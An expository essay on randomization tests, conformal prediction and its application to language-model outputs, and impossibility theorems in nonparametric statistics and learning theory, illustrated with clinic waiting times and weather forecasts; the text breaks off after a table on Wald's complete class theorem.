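She can choose four cups one after another in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways. Each set of four can be chosen in 24 orders, so there are 1,680/24 = 70 possible sets, and only one is right. If she can't taste the difference, she has a 1 in 70 chance, or 1.4%, of choosing the right set.

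With eight cups, a less than perfect score is weak evidence. She can pick three of the right cups and one wrong one in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, so someone who can't taste the difference does at least that well 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, only a perfect score counts. With twelve cups, six of each kind, there are 924 possible sets, and someone who can't taste the difference picks at least five of the right six with probability 37/924, or 4%. She could therefore pick one wrong cup and still meet the standard.

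The 1 in 70 chance does not depend on how the woman chooses. She may prefer thick china or hotter tea, or even be certain to pick the same four cups however the experimenter prepared them. Because lots determined which cups got milk first, any four she picks have exactly a 1 in 70 chance of being the right ones. Fisher pointed out that nobody can make eight cups alike in every other respect, and that random assignment removes the need to.

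He also showed what can happen without it. If the experimenter puts sugar in all the cups where the milk was poured first and in none of the others, the woman can easily separate the two groups by sweetness. Even if she has to guess which group is which, her chance of a perfect score is one half, or 35 in 70.

The clinic can use the same calculation for its nurse. Suppose it draws four of eight mornings by lot, the nurse works on those four, and they have the four shortest average waits. If her presence made no difference on any morning, each morning's waits would have been the same whichever mornings the clinic had drawn, so the probability of this result is 1 in 70. This holds whatever distribution the waits have, even if they depend on each other or are fixed numbers. For a less clear-cut result, the clinic calculates the difference in average waits for each of the 70 possible assignments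 and finds the share of these differences that are at least as large as the real one. Statisticians call this a randomization test or permutation test.

### When nobody shuffled the data

Fisher (1935), in *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, applied similar arithmetic to data that did not come from an experiment. Among twins of known criminals, 10 of the 13 identical twins had also been convicted, compared with 2 of the 17 fraternal twins. If the type of twin makes no difference, any 12 of the 30 were equally likely to be the ones convicted. The probability that at least 10 of those 12 would be identical twins is then about 1 in 2,150, whatever the general rate of conviction.

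Here no randomization made the possibilities equally probable, so Fisher had to assume that the data were accurate, homogeneous and unselected. If the collector had found the identical twins through prison records and the fraternal twins through parish registers, the calculation would be worthless. Without randomization, the equal probabilities depend on an assumption about the world called exchangeability.

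### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. It turns a permutation test into a forecast by excluding values of the next outcome that would be unusual among the recorded outcomes. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. Let α be the error rate the user will accept, such as 10%.

1. Fit a predictor f to one part of the data.
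2. Choose a score function, which measures how badly an outcome y disagrees with the prediction for inputs x. For waiting times, the simplest is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Calculate the score of each of n other cases, which had no part in the fitting. These cases are the calibration set.
4. Sort the n scores and take the kth smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up if necessary. This is the conformal quantile, q.
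5. For a new case, the prediction set contains every outcome with a score of at most q.

Suppose the clinic fits a predictor to last year's records and then notes its errors for 19 more patients. In minutes, from smallest to largest, they are

0.5, 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 4.5, 5, 6, 7, 7.5, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17, 31.

For a 90% target, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 17 minutes. If the program predicts 25 minutes for the next patient, the clinic announces a wait of 8 to 42 minutes.

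### Why the coverage is 90%

The proof requires only that the 19 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable. The clinic fitted the predictor to other data, so swapping two of the 20 patients only swaps their errors, and the 20 errors are exchangeable too. If no two errors are equal, the new patient's error has probability 1/20 of holding each rank, from smallest to largest.

The interval contains the true wait if the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19. This happens exactly when the new error is among the 18 smallest of all 20. If it is, at most 17 of the others are below it, so the 18th smallest of them is above it. If it ranks 19th or 20th, at least 18 of the others are below it, and the interval misses. The coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

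In general the coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution, the accuracy of the predictor or the size of the sample.

Adding 1 to n matters when n is small. With ten calibration errors, the method uses the tenth smallest, because the ninth would give coverage of only 9/11, or 82%, even though 90% of the errors are no larger than it. With fewer than nine errors, k is greater than n, and the only set with guaranteed 90% coverage is the set of all possible waits.

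The same steps work for yes-or-no outcomes. If the weather office forecasts a probability of rain, the score can be one minus the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With q = 0.7, the prediction set contains every outcome with a forecast probability of at least 30%. A forecast of 80% rain gives the set "rain", and a forecast of 60% gives "rain or dry", which rules out neither outcome. Wet days come in runs, so the office has less reason than the clinic to assume exchangeability.

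### Testing every possible outcome

Splitting the data leaves fewer records for fitting. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using every record for both fitting and calibration. For each candidate wait y, the clinic adds the new patient to the records as if y were the true wait, refits the predictor, and calculates the errors of all n + 1 patients. It includes y in the prediction set unless the new patient's error is among the largest 10%.

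When y is the true wait, the new patient's record is used in the fit in the same way as the others, as long as the fitting method ignores the order of the records. The rank argument then applies. Wasserman does this with a linear model and stresses that the coverage holds whether or not the relationship is linear. The disadvantage is that the clinic has to refit the predictor for each candidate y, although some models allow shortcuts.

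This procedure runs a permutation test for each candidate wait. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes the hypothesis being tested as the exchangeability of the whole list of n + 1 cases. The paper uses this to give a short proof of the known result that every method with guaranteed coverage for all exchangeable distributions is a form of conformal prediction.

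The proof starts with any 20 records and the distribution that produces exactly these records in a random order. This distribution is exchangeable, so a method with guaranteed 90% coverage has to succeed in at least 90% of the possible orders. The same is true for any other 20 records. A rule that rejects at most 10% of the orders of every list is a permutation test, and the outcomes that such a test doesn't reject form a conformal prediction set. If the clinic assumes only exchangeability, it can choose the score function, but it can't find a fundamentally different method.

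### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, including the selection of the calibration patients. If many clinics each collect 19 errors and announce one interval, 90% of the intervals contain the wait. A single clinic that keeps using the same 19 errors may have a success rate above or below 90%.

If the data are i.i.d. and the errors are continuous, we can say how much higher or lower. The share of future errors that are smaller than a randomly drawn error is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of errors. The clinic's long-run coverage is therefore distributed like the 18th smallest of 19 random numbers between 0 and 1. This is the Beta(18, 2) distribution, with mean 0.9 and variance

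α(1 − α)/(n + 2) = 0.09/21.

The standard deviation of the clinic's long-run coverage is about 6.5 percentage points. The coverage has a 42% chance of being below 90% and an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 999 calibration errors, the standard deviation falls to just under one percentage point.

A clinic that wants to be confident in its own interval can collect 29 errors and use the largest. Its long-run coverage is then below 90% only if all 29 errors fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which has probability 0.9^29, or less than 5%. This kind of guarantee needs i.i.d. data, whereas exchangeability is enough to guarantee average coverage.

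The 90% is also an average over patients, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Intervals of the same width for everybody might contain 98% of the waits on quiet mornings and 82% on busy ones. The clinic can calibrate separately for a few large groups, but no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of patient and every distribution while keeping the intervals useful.

A parametric model can. Tibshirani and colleagues (the same 2026 paper) contrast conformal prediction with the textbook interval for linear regression with normal errors of constant variance. When there are no inputs, that interval is

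ȳ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where ȳ is the average of the recorded waits, s their standard deviation (with n − 1 in the denominator), and t a number from a standard table. For 19 waits and 90% coverage it extends about 1.78 standard deviations on each side. With inputs, the formula changes, but the coverage is exactly 90% for every value of the inputs, so it would hold on busy mornings and quiet ones alike. If the errors aren't normal or their variance isn't constant, the clinic loses this guarantee.

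### What a bad model costs

Suppose the clinic's waits are exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, and its program predicts 60 minutes for everyone. With a large calibration set, the conformal quantile is about 59 minutes, because only a tenth of patients wait less than one minute. The interval runs from 1 to 119 minutes and contains 90% of the waits, as it should. But an interval from 0 to 23 minutes also contains 90% of them and is only a fifth as long.

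A moderately wrong model needs a smaller correction. A normal distribution fitted to these waits puts the 95th percentile too low, at 26.4 minutes. If the score is the wait minus 26.4 minutes, the 95% quantile of the scores in a large calibration set is about 3.6 minutes. Adding this to 26.4 gives the correct limit of 30. This is weak modeling in Wasserman's sense, and the guarantee comes from exchangeability.

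The score function determines how well the set fits the problem. With the absolute error, every interval has the same width. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a scaled score that divides the error by its predicted typical size. If errors are typically 5 minutes on quiet mornings and 15 on busy ones, and the scaled quantile is 2, the clinic announces its prediction plus or minus 10 minutes on quiet mornings and plus or minus 30 on busy ones. Another score starts from estimated percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th, and moves both ends of the interval outward or inward by the same amount until the intervals cover the required share of the calibration data. This suits waiting times, which have a long tail on one side only.

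Tibshirani and colleagues show that scoring each outcome by one divided by its true density given the inputs produces the smallest sets on average among all methods with guaranteed coverage for exchangeable data. This score leaves out the least probable outcomes first. Knowing the data-generating distribution would therefore still help, and a good parametric model approximates it. Modeling assumptions affect how useful the sets are, but the coverage guarantee does not depend on them.

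### When exchangeability fails

The proof fails if the new patient differs systematically from the calibration patients. Suppose waits are exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, so that 90% of them fall within the clinic's calibrated upper limit of 23 minutes. If a winter epidemic then doubles the mean, the limit holds for only 68% of patients, and the clinic cannot detect the change from the old data.

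Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured such a loss using 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated 90% intervals on another quarter, and tested on the rest. Over 5,000 random splits, the average coverage was 90.2%. They then drew new test sets in which certain values of two inputs, frequency and a measure of the air layer along the wing, were more common. The relationship between inputs and noise had not changed, but the average coverage fell to 82.2% because the errors were larger for some kinds of measurement than for others.

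Exchangeability can also fail because of what analysts do with the calibration set. A clinic might remove patients whose waits the program predicted badly, because those days seemed unusual. The remaining errors are then too small, since the clinic can't remove the next patient before knowing how wrong the prediction is. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to language models, rules out filtering the calibration cases by whether the model was right. A subtler mistake is to compare two predictors on the calibration set, keep the one with the smaller errors, and calibrate it on the same cases. The chosen predictor may have done better partly because it happened to suit those patients, and the next patient wasn't used in the choice.

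### Correcting a known shift

If the clinic knows how its patients have changed, it can restore the guarantee by giving the calibration errors unequal weights. Tibshirani and colleagues consider covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome for given inputs does not. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = (new density of x) / (old density of x).

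Suppose half of the patients used to come on busy mornings and now 80% do. The weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for busy mornings and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for quiet ones. Of the 19 calibration patients, 9 came on busy mornings and 10 on quiet ones, and the next patient arrives on a busy morning. The weights add up to

9 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.4 + 1.6 = 20.

Each busy-morning error therefore has an 8% share and each quiet-morning error has a 2% share. The remaining 8% belongs to the new patient, whose error the method treats as infinite because nobody knows it yet. The clinic goes up the sorted list until the shares add up to at least 90%. If the largest error, 31 minutes, came from a busy morning, the shares of the smaller errors add up to only 84%, so the clinic must use 31 minutes instead of 17.

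To see why this works, suppose someone shows the clinic all 20 patients with their waits but hides which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is the new one with probability 1/20, and the original proof used only this fact. After the shift, a patient with inputs x is the new one with probability proportional to w(x), because the shift made such patients w(x) times as common. The rest of the proof is the same, with these probabilities in place of 1/20. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that many conformal methods have this structure. Each reveals part of the information about the data and assumes a distribution for the rest.

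In the noise experiment, weighting by the known ratio raised average coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%. In practice the ratio is unknown, but it can be estimated from the inputs of new cases, without their outcomes. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones gives odds that a case is new, and these odds are proportional to w(x). Weights estimated this way gave average coverage of 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests.

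Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly measured by (Σw)²/Σw². For the clinic's 19 patients it is about 14, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. If the shift is so large that hardly any old patients resemble the new ones, the clinic may have to give a prediction range that includes every possible wait.

Weighting also brings back assumptions about the distribution. The clinic has to know the ratio or estimate it well, and every kind of new patient must have been possible before. Waits on a busy morning must still have the same distribution as before, so weighting can't help if they have become longer because a doctor left. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the new distribution also must not depend on the calibration data. This condition fails if the clinic posts its predictions and patients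 use them to decide when to come. Weighted methods exist for such feedback too, but they require knowing how the choice of new cases depends on the earlier data.

When nobody knows what has changed, the clinic can still give older records less weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) fixes the weights in advance and limits the possible loss of coverage. The limit depends on how much the distribution of the list of errors changes when the new error trades places with an old one, as measured by total variation distance. Suppose this distance is at most 0.02 for the ten most recent patients and 0.2 for the nine older ones. With equal weights, coverage is at least

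90% − (10 × 0.02 + 9 × 0.2)/20 = 80%.

If each older patient counts only a tenth as much, the minimum rises to about 87%, and the 19 errors are worth about 12. But the clinic can't measure these distances without the outcomes it is trying to predict, so the bound gives a reason for preferring recent data without telling the clinic what its coverage is. (Other versions adjust the interval after each outcome and can do without any probability distribution for the data.)

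### Guarantees for language models

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question gives each option a probability, so conformal prediction works as it does for rain. The score is one minus the probability of the correct option. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated 16 open models on questions from one subject and tested them on questions from another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Each question had six options, and the target coverage was 90%. Every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models the median coverage across pairs was also below 90%.

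They then weighted the calibration questions. The ratio of densities can't be estimated for raw text, because there are too many possible questions, so they first used a program to turn each question into 384 numbers representing its meaning. Median coverage rose for every model, and the sets became somewhat larger. The method needs a batch of questions from the new subject, though not their answers, and its guarantee contains a loss term like the one for old records. The models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are far weaker than those of late 2026. Better models should produce smaller sets, but questions about law would still not be exchangeable with questions about physics.

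Free text has no short list of options, so the guarantee has to take another form. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes one method, conformal factuality, which splits an answer into separate claims, scores each for how likely it is to be wrong, and keeps only the claims that score below a threshold.

The threshold comes from 19 calibration answers that people have already checked. For each one, we record the program's highest confidence in any false claim. The threshold is the 18th smallest of these 19 numbers, and the program deletes from a new answer every claim with confidence at or below it. By the rank argument, the probability that the new answer contains a false claim above the threshold is at most 10%. So with a probability of at least 90%, every remaining claim is correct, meaning that the reference answer supports it.

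Deleting the whole answer would also satisfy this guarantee, so *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the number of surviving claims as the measure of quality. That number depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the program recognizes those errors, just as the width of the clinic's intervals depends on its predictor.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) uses a different guarantee. The model produces several answers to a question, and the method selects a set of them that contains at least one correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is weaker for the user, who still has to find the correct answer. The method also can't meet it if the model too often produces no correct answer, since it can only select from the answers the model produces.

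These guarantees are also marginal. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrates on questions about inventions and landmarks together. The standard method reaches its target on average across the two topics, but not for each topic separately. A version that adapts the threshold to the question comes close to the target for both.

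The proofs use two kinds of randomness. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), for example, assumes that answers are sampled independently from the model and that users' prompts are exchangeable. The developer controls the sampling. The developer can also draw calibration prompts at random from last week's traffic, which justifies the guarantee for other prompts drawn from that week. Extending the guarantee to next week's prompts requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, which depends on the users.

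## What cannot be known without stronger assumptions?

Exchangeability is enough to give the clinic a valid range for the next patient's wait, but even the stronger assumption that the waits are i.i.d. is not enough to give one for the average wait. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful confidence interval for a mean is valid for every distribution. Statisticians have since found similar limits on classifiers, prediction sets and tests.

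### The average wait

Suppose a clinic has a method that turns 100 recorded waiting times into a confidence interval for the mean waiting time. The interval contains the true mean with probability at least 95%, whatever the distribution of waiting times, as long as the mean is finite. At this clinic the true mean is 20 minutes.

Another clinic could have the same distribution of waits, except that each patient has a 0.0001 probability of waiting 600,020 minutes instead, which is more than a year. This would raise the mean to 80 minutes. But 0.9999^100 is about 0.99, so about 99% of samples of 100 patients would contain no such wait and look exactly like samples from the original clinic.

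The method must also work at the altered clinic, so its interval there must contain 80 with probability at least 95%. Even if the interval contains 80 in every sample with a very long wait, it must also contain 80 in about 94.9% of the samples without one. Those samples look like the original clinic's, so the original clinic's interval contains 80 with probability at least 94.9%, although its true mean is 20. Making the long wait rarer and longer brings this figure as close to 95% as we like.

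The same argument works for a mean of 1,000 minutes, or a million. The original clinic's interval must therefore contain each of these numbers with probability at least 95%, so it must have no upper limit at least 95% of the time. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates the theorem and shows that it also rules out useful guarantees for the variance, for the difference between the mean and the median, and for the expected error of any estimate of the mean.

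The clinic can still set a lower limit on the mean wait. Waits can't be negative, so rare values can raise the mean a great deal but can't lower it much. The clinic can count every wait above an hour as an hour and calculate the average. With 738 waits, it can be 95% confident that the true mean is no more than 2.7 minutes below this capped average.

Tests have the same problem as intervals. If a test of the mean rejects the true value with probability at most 5% for every distribution, it also rejects any wrong value with probability at most 5%, so it is no better than rejecting at random. The usual t-test does better only because it exceeds the 5% limit for some distributions. Suppose every patient waits 19 minutes, except for one in 10,000 who waits 10,019 minutes. The mean wait is 20 minutes, but in 99% of samples of 100 patients, every wait is 19 minutes. Because these samples have no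 variation, the t-test rejects the true mean.

This is consistent with the central limit theorem, which makes the t-test approximately correct for any one distribution with finite variance, given enough data. How much data is enough depends on the distribution. In this example it is far more than 10,000 patients, and no amount is enough for all distributions.

The clinic can solve the problem if it knows a little about its waits. If it sends everyone home after ten hours, no wait exceeds 600 minutes, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid interval that extends 81 minutes on each side with 100 waits and 8 minutes with 10,000. If the clinic knows that the standard deviation is at most 20 minutes, 100 waits are enough for a margin of 9 minutes. Knowing only that the variance is finite doesn't help, since the altered clinic's variance is finite too. The clinic could also report the median,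 which lies between the 40th and 61st shortest of 100 i.i.d. waits with probability at least 96%, whatever their distribution.

### Classifiers that learn slowly

The weather office wants to predict rain from its evening measurements. Some methods are consistent for every distribution, meaning that their error rate approaches the lowest any rule could achieve as data accumulate. For example, the office can divide the range of measurements into small cells, shrink them slowly as it collects more data, and take a majority vote among past evenings in the same cell. *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (Devroye, 1982) proves that nobody can state in advance how fast such a method will learn without stronger assumptions about the distribution.

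Suppose the measurements distinguish a million equally common kinds of evening. Rain always follows some kinds and never follows the others, and a coin toss for each kind determined which. After 1,000 evenings, at least 99.9% of the kinds are still new to the office, and any prediction about a new kind has a 50% chance of being right. The expected error rate is therefore at least

½ × (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000 = 49.95%.

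This error rate is an average over the coin tosses, so any method must have an error rate this high for at least one arrangement. A perfect rule exists for that arrangement, but the method does hardly better than guessing.

With a hundred million evenings, the office would learn this arrangement easily, but it would fail again on an arrangement with more kinds. A single arrangement can also make the method fail at every sample size. It has infinitely many kinds of evening, and their probabilities fall so slowly that the kinds the office hasn't yet seen always have a substantial total probability. No single unseen kind is common enough for a lucky guess to matter much.

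For any method, there is an arrangement of this sort in which a perfect rule exists but the expected error after n evenings is always at least 1/(16 + log₁₀ n). That is 4.5% after a million evenings and 3.6% after a trillion. We could replace this formula with any other that starts at 1/16 or below and decreases to zero, however slowly. (Devroye's 1982 theorem established the excess error for infinitely many sample sizes, and a later version covers all of them.)

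Restricting the possible rules can help. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that no useful guarantee holds for all distributions if the set of rules has infinite VC dimension, but learning may still be fast for each distribution separately. Suppose region 1 has one weather station, region 2 has two, and so on, and rain falls only at some of the stations in one region. The VC dimension is infinite because the stations in any region can be wet or dry in every combination. Yet one wet station is enough to identify the region, and then only finitely many stations remain to be learned.

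*A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) identifies exactly which sets of rules require arbitrarily slow learning, for problems in which rules in the set can achieve an error rate as close to zero as we like. Suppose an opponent chooses one input, then two more, then three more, and so on. Learning can be arbitrarily slow if the opponent can keep choosing inputs forever so that, whatever the labels are, some rule in the set agrees with all the labels so far.

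Statisticians can also derive learning rates by assuming that the chance of rain changes smoothly with the measurements, but no finite set of data can confirm that it does. The bounds for empirical risk minimization don't need this assumption because they compare the chosen rule only with the best rule in a fixed set.

### Coverage for each kind of patient

Conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage on average over all patients. The clinic might prefer 90% coverage for every exact combination of inputs, such as age, temperature and time of arrival. If the inputs vary continuously, so that no exact combination has positive probability, a guarantee for every combination and every distribution requires infinitely wide intervals. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) cites Vovk (2012), Lei and Wasserman (2014), and Barber and colleagues (2021) on the limits of such guarantees.

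The construction resembles Bahadur and Savage's. It starts with a small group of patients who have almost identical inputs and make up one in 10,000 patients. It then compares the original clinic with an altered one where everyone in this group waits 1,000 minutes and nothing else is different. In 99% of samples of 100 patients, nobody belongs to the group, so the two clinics' records look the same. At the altered clinic, the interval for someone in the group must contain 1,000 minutes with probability at least 90%, so at the original clinic it must contain 1,000 minutes with almost the same probability. The same argument works for any number of minutes and any small group, so almost every patient's interval must usually have no upper limit.

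A clinic could ask for less, such as 90% coverage within every group that contains at least 10% of its patients, however anyone defines the group. It can do this by giving everyone a 99% interval. If only 1% of all patients fall outside their intervals, then at most 10% of such a group can. For exponential waits with a mean of 10 minutes, this doubles the upper limit from 23 minutes to 46. Barber and colleagues showed in 2021 that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better. Calibrating separately for a few large groups, chosen in advance, avoids most of this widening.

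### Testing conditional independence

If humidity doesn't help a forecaster who already knows the air pressure to predict tomorrow's rainfall, then humidity and rainfall are conditionally independent given pressure. Researchers test for conditional independence to learn whether a variable adds information, and some methods for finding causes rely on many such tests.

Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that no test of conditional independence can work for all continuous distributions. If a test has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% for every such distribution in which the variables are conditionally independent, its probability of detecting any given dependence is also at most 5%, however strong the dependence is and however much data there is.

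The proof works by hiding one variable in the decimals of another. Suppose humidity does matter, and on one day the pressure is 1012.3 and the humidity is 64.2%. If we change the pressure to 1012.3000642, and do the same for every other day, anyone who knows the exact altered pressure also knows the humidity. Humidity then adds no information, so conditional independence holds. But the altered data are practically the same as the original data, in which humidity mattered. A test could be designed to detect this particular code, but for any given test there is another code, perhaps using later digits or a more complicated scheme, that it would miss.

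If the office records pressure only as high or low, the readings have no decimals that could hide information. Assuming the days are i.i.d., the office can run a permutation test by shuffling the humidity readings among days with the same pressure. If it records exact pressures, it has to assume something about how humidity depends on pressure, for instance that the relationship is smooth.

### Is there a better predictor in the set?

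Suppose the office's chosen rule is wrong on 20% of test days. More data might help the office find a better rule if its set contains one; otherwise, it needs different rules or different measurements. Müller and colleagues ask whether data can show if the set contains a better rule without assumptions about the distribution.

An upper limit on the lowest error rate in the set is easy to find, because the best rule is at least as good as any rule the office has tested. A lower limit is harder because it has to hold for every rule in the set at once, but the office can find one if the rules are too simple to fit the data perfectly. For example, if the best rule on 1,000 days is wrong on 20% of them, a bound from Müller and colleagues gives 95% confidence that no rule in the set has a true error rate below 16.5%.

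The difficulty begins when the rules are flexible enough to fit much larger datasets perfectly. Let n be the number of days in the data and N the size of a larger dataset that some rule in the set can always fit without error. If a method's lower limits are valid with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution, then the probability that it announces a limit above zero is at most

α + n²/(2N).

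To prove this, we draw a list of N days from the true distribution, then draw n days from the list with replacement. The list now serves as the data-generating distribution. Some rule is right about every day on it, so the lowest possible error rate is zero, and a valid method must return zero with probability at least 1 − α. If we drew the n days without replacement, they would be ordinary draws from the true distribution. The two ways of drawing differ only when the same day is drawn twice, which has probability at most n²/(2N).

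With 1,000 days and rules that can fit 10 million, this probability is 5%, so a method with 95% confidence gives a positive limit at most 10% of the time, even if every rule in the set is poor. A method that ignored the data and gave an absurdly high limit 5% of the time would also be valid. With rules that can fit a billion days, no valid method can give a positive limit more than 5.05% of the time.

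When N is between n and about n², the answer depends on the kind of predictor. A regression tree sorts patients into groups and predicts the same wait for everyone in a group. Among 1,000 patients, a given tree with up to about 135,000 different predictions has at least a 97.5% chance of predicting the same wait for two of them. If no two waits are equal, the tree is wrong about at least one of those two patients. Müller and colleagues use this to construct a valid lower limit above zero, even though some tree in the set fits all the data perfectly.

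For linear predictors, however, with 1,000 patients and 100,000 normally distributed inputs, any valid method with 95% confidence gives a positive limit at most about 10% of the time. This is because very noisy waits then produce almost the same data as waits that follow an exact linear formula with unknown coefficients.

### Distributions that no test can tell apart

These proofs all compare the true situation with another that produces nearly the same data but requires a different answer. Let D be the total variation distance between the two distributions of the whole dataset. If no answer is right in both situations, then for any method

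P(right in one) + P(right in the other) ≤ 1 + D.

When 99% of samples look the same, D is at most 0.01, so a method can't be right more than 50.5% of the time in both situations. Devroye varies this argument by averaging over many arrangements instead of using one alternative, while Shah and Peters choose the alternative to suit the test.

A quantity is easier to estimate if it changes only a little when the distribution changes a little. Altering the waits of one patient in 10,000 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.0001, so it hardly affects the share of patients who wait more than half an hour or the error rate of a fixed rule. But it can change the mean wait by any amount.

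No test can reliably detect small departures from the fragile assumptions that Wasserman describes, such as linearity. His notes also show that the accuracy of an estimate can be fragile, even when the data are normal and only their mean is unknown.

Suppose the clinic estimates how many minutes a new booking system saves, and knows that the system can't make waits longer. If the average saving in the data is less than two standard errors, the clinic reports zero. Otherwise it reports the average.

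- If the true saving is zero, the report is exactly right 97.7% of the time.
- If the true saving is one standard error, the report is always wrong by at least one standard error, because it is either zero or more than two.

The best test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the difference between these cases only 26% of the time. So the clinic can't tell from the data whether its report is nearly always exact or never close. More data would reduce the standard error, but the same problem would then occur with a smaller saving.

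Wasserman concludes that, in general, pure prediction needs few assumptions, whereas inference, such as estimating parameters or measuring uncertainty, needs more. This is a good rule of thumb, but ruling out slow learning and guaranteeing coverage for each kind of patient are prediction problems that also need stronger assumptions. Prediction needs few assumptions when we average over all cases and compare the result with a fixed set of predictors.

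### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert published a more sweeping result. Suppose the office makes three yes-or-no measurements each evening, so there are eight possible kinds of evening, and each kind is always followed by the same weather the next day. The office has seen six of the kinds. There are four possible combinations of weather after the other two, A and B. The table shows how many errors two learners make on A and B under each combination.

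| Weather after A and B | Predicts rain for both | Predicts rain for A, dry for B |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, rain | 0 | 1 |
| Rain, dry | 1 | 0 |
| Dry, rain | 1 | 2 |
| Dry, dry | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other pair of predictions also averages one error in two, whatever happened after the six kinds of evening the office has seen and however the learner used that information. Wolpert's theorem extends this to any finite number of inputs and to outcomes that involve chance. If we count only errors on new inputs and weight all possible situations equally, every learner has an expected error rate of one half. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that for every distribution on which a classifier does well, there is an inverse one on which it does badly.

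Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". On this view, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on past data has no more formal justification than choosing the rule with the most errors. Wolpert claimed only that mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer one algorithm over another, not that all algorithms do equally well in practice.

### Are all learners equally good?

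Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, first object to the equal weights. Giving every possible 30-day month the same probability means assuming that a fair coin determines the weather each day. An office that made this assumption would still put the chance of rain at 50% after 29 wet days in a row. It would also be 96% sure, before seeing any data, that the month would have between 10 and 20 wet days. Equal weights therefore express near certainty that the weather has no pattern, rather than ignorance about it, and no method could learn anything in such a world.

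We could instead treat every daily chance of rain between 0 and 1 as equally probable, as Bayes did. After 29 wet days, the forecast would then be 30/31, or 97%. Both choices are "uniform", but only this one lets past days change the forecast.

Wolpert replied that other weights could favor any learner, and that if we average over all possible ways of choosing the weights, the learners are again equivalent. He therefore thought that anyone who prefers one learner has to show that the true weights favor it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average gives equal weight to every way of choosing the weights, and that this equal weighting also needs a justification. They also see no reason to suppose that learning problems have true probabilities at all. Some of Wolpert's critics had argued that regularities in the real world make the weights unequal, but in doing so they accepted a burden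 of proof that should have been Wolpert's.

A weaker theorem holds without averaging. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it fails and another learner succeeds. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), Gordon Belot proves results of this kind for predicting binary sequences. For every method, there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in other cases too. This contradicts the claim that all learners are equal, because some are strictly better than others, though none is best.

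Sterkenburg and Grünwald's other objection is that many standard methods don't work from data alone. Empirical risk minimization has two inputs, the data and a set of predictors. It is reasonable to demand that it do well relative to whatever set the user supplies, and it does. With 1,000 rules and 2,120 days, its expected error rate is at most about 4 percentage points above the lowest in the set. If the best rule in the set has an error rate of 18% and the worst 60%, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the data gives an expected error rate of at most about 22%, while choosing the one with the most errors gives at least about 56%. These bounds hold for any distribution with those error rates, so the two methods of choosing a rule are not equally good.

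Both theorems are correct. If there are very many possible evenings and a coin toss determines the weather after each one, almost every rule has an error rate close to 50%. The best and worst rules in the set are then about equally good, so it hardly matters which one the method finds.

The user still needs i.i.d. data and a well-chosen set of predictors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying the set leads back to David Hume's problem of induction, the problem of what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. But people usually choose the set for a particular task, using what they know about it, so they don't need to show that the whole world is easy to learn. This argument works less well for large neural networks, where it is hard to separate the method from the set. The network's design, the training program and the starting weights all influence which predictor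 training finds, and nobody states the resulting assumption.

### Does every good procedure have a prior?

A Bayesian can agree that learning requires assumptions and add that they should be stated as a prior, which gives each possible distribution a probability before anyone sees the data. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, seems to make a prior unavoidable.

Return to the months that are either wet, with a 0.9 chance of rain each day, or dry, with a 0.1 chance. The office sees one day and has to guess which kind of month it is. These are its error rates:

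| Procedure | In a wet month | In a dry month |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "wet" | 0% | 100% |
| Always guess "dry" | 100% | 0% |
| Guess the kind that matches the day | 10% | 10% |
| Guess the opposite kind | 90% | 90% |

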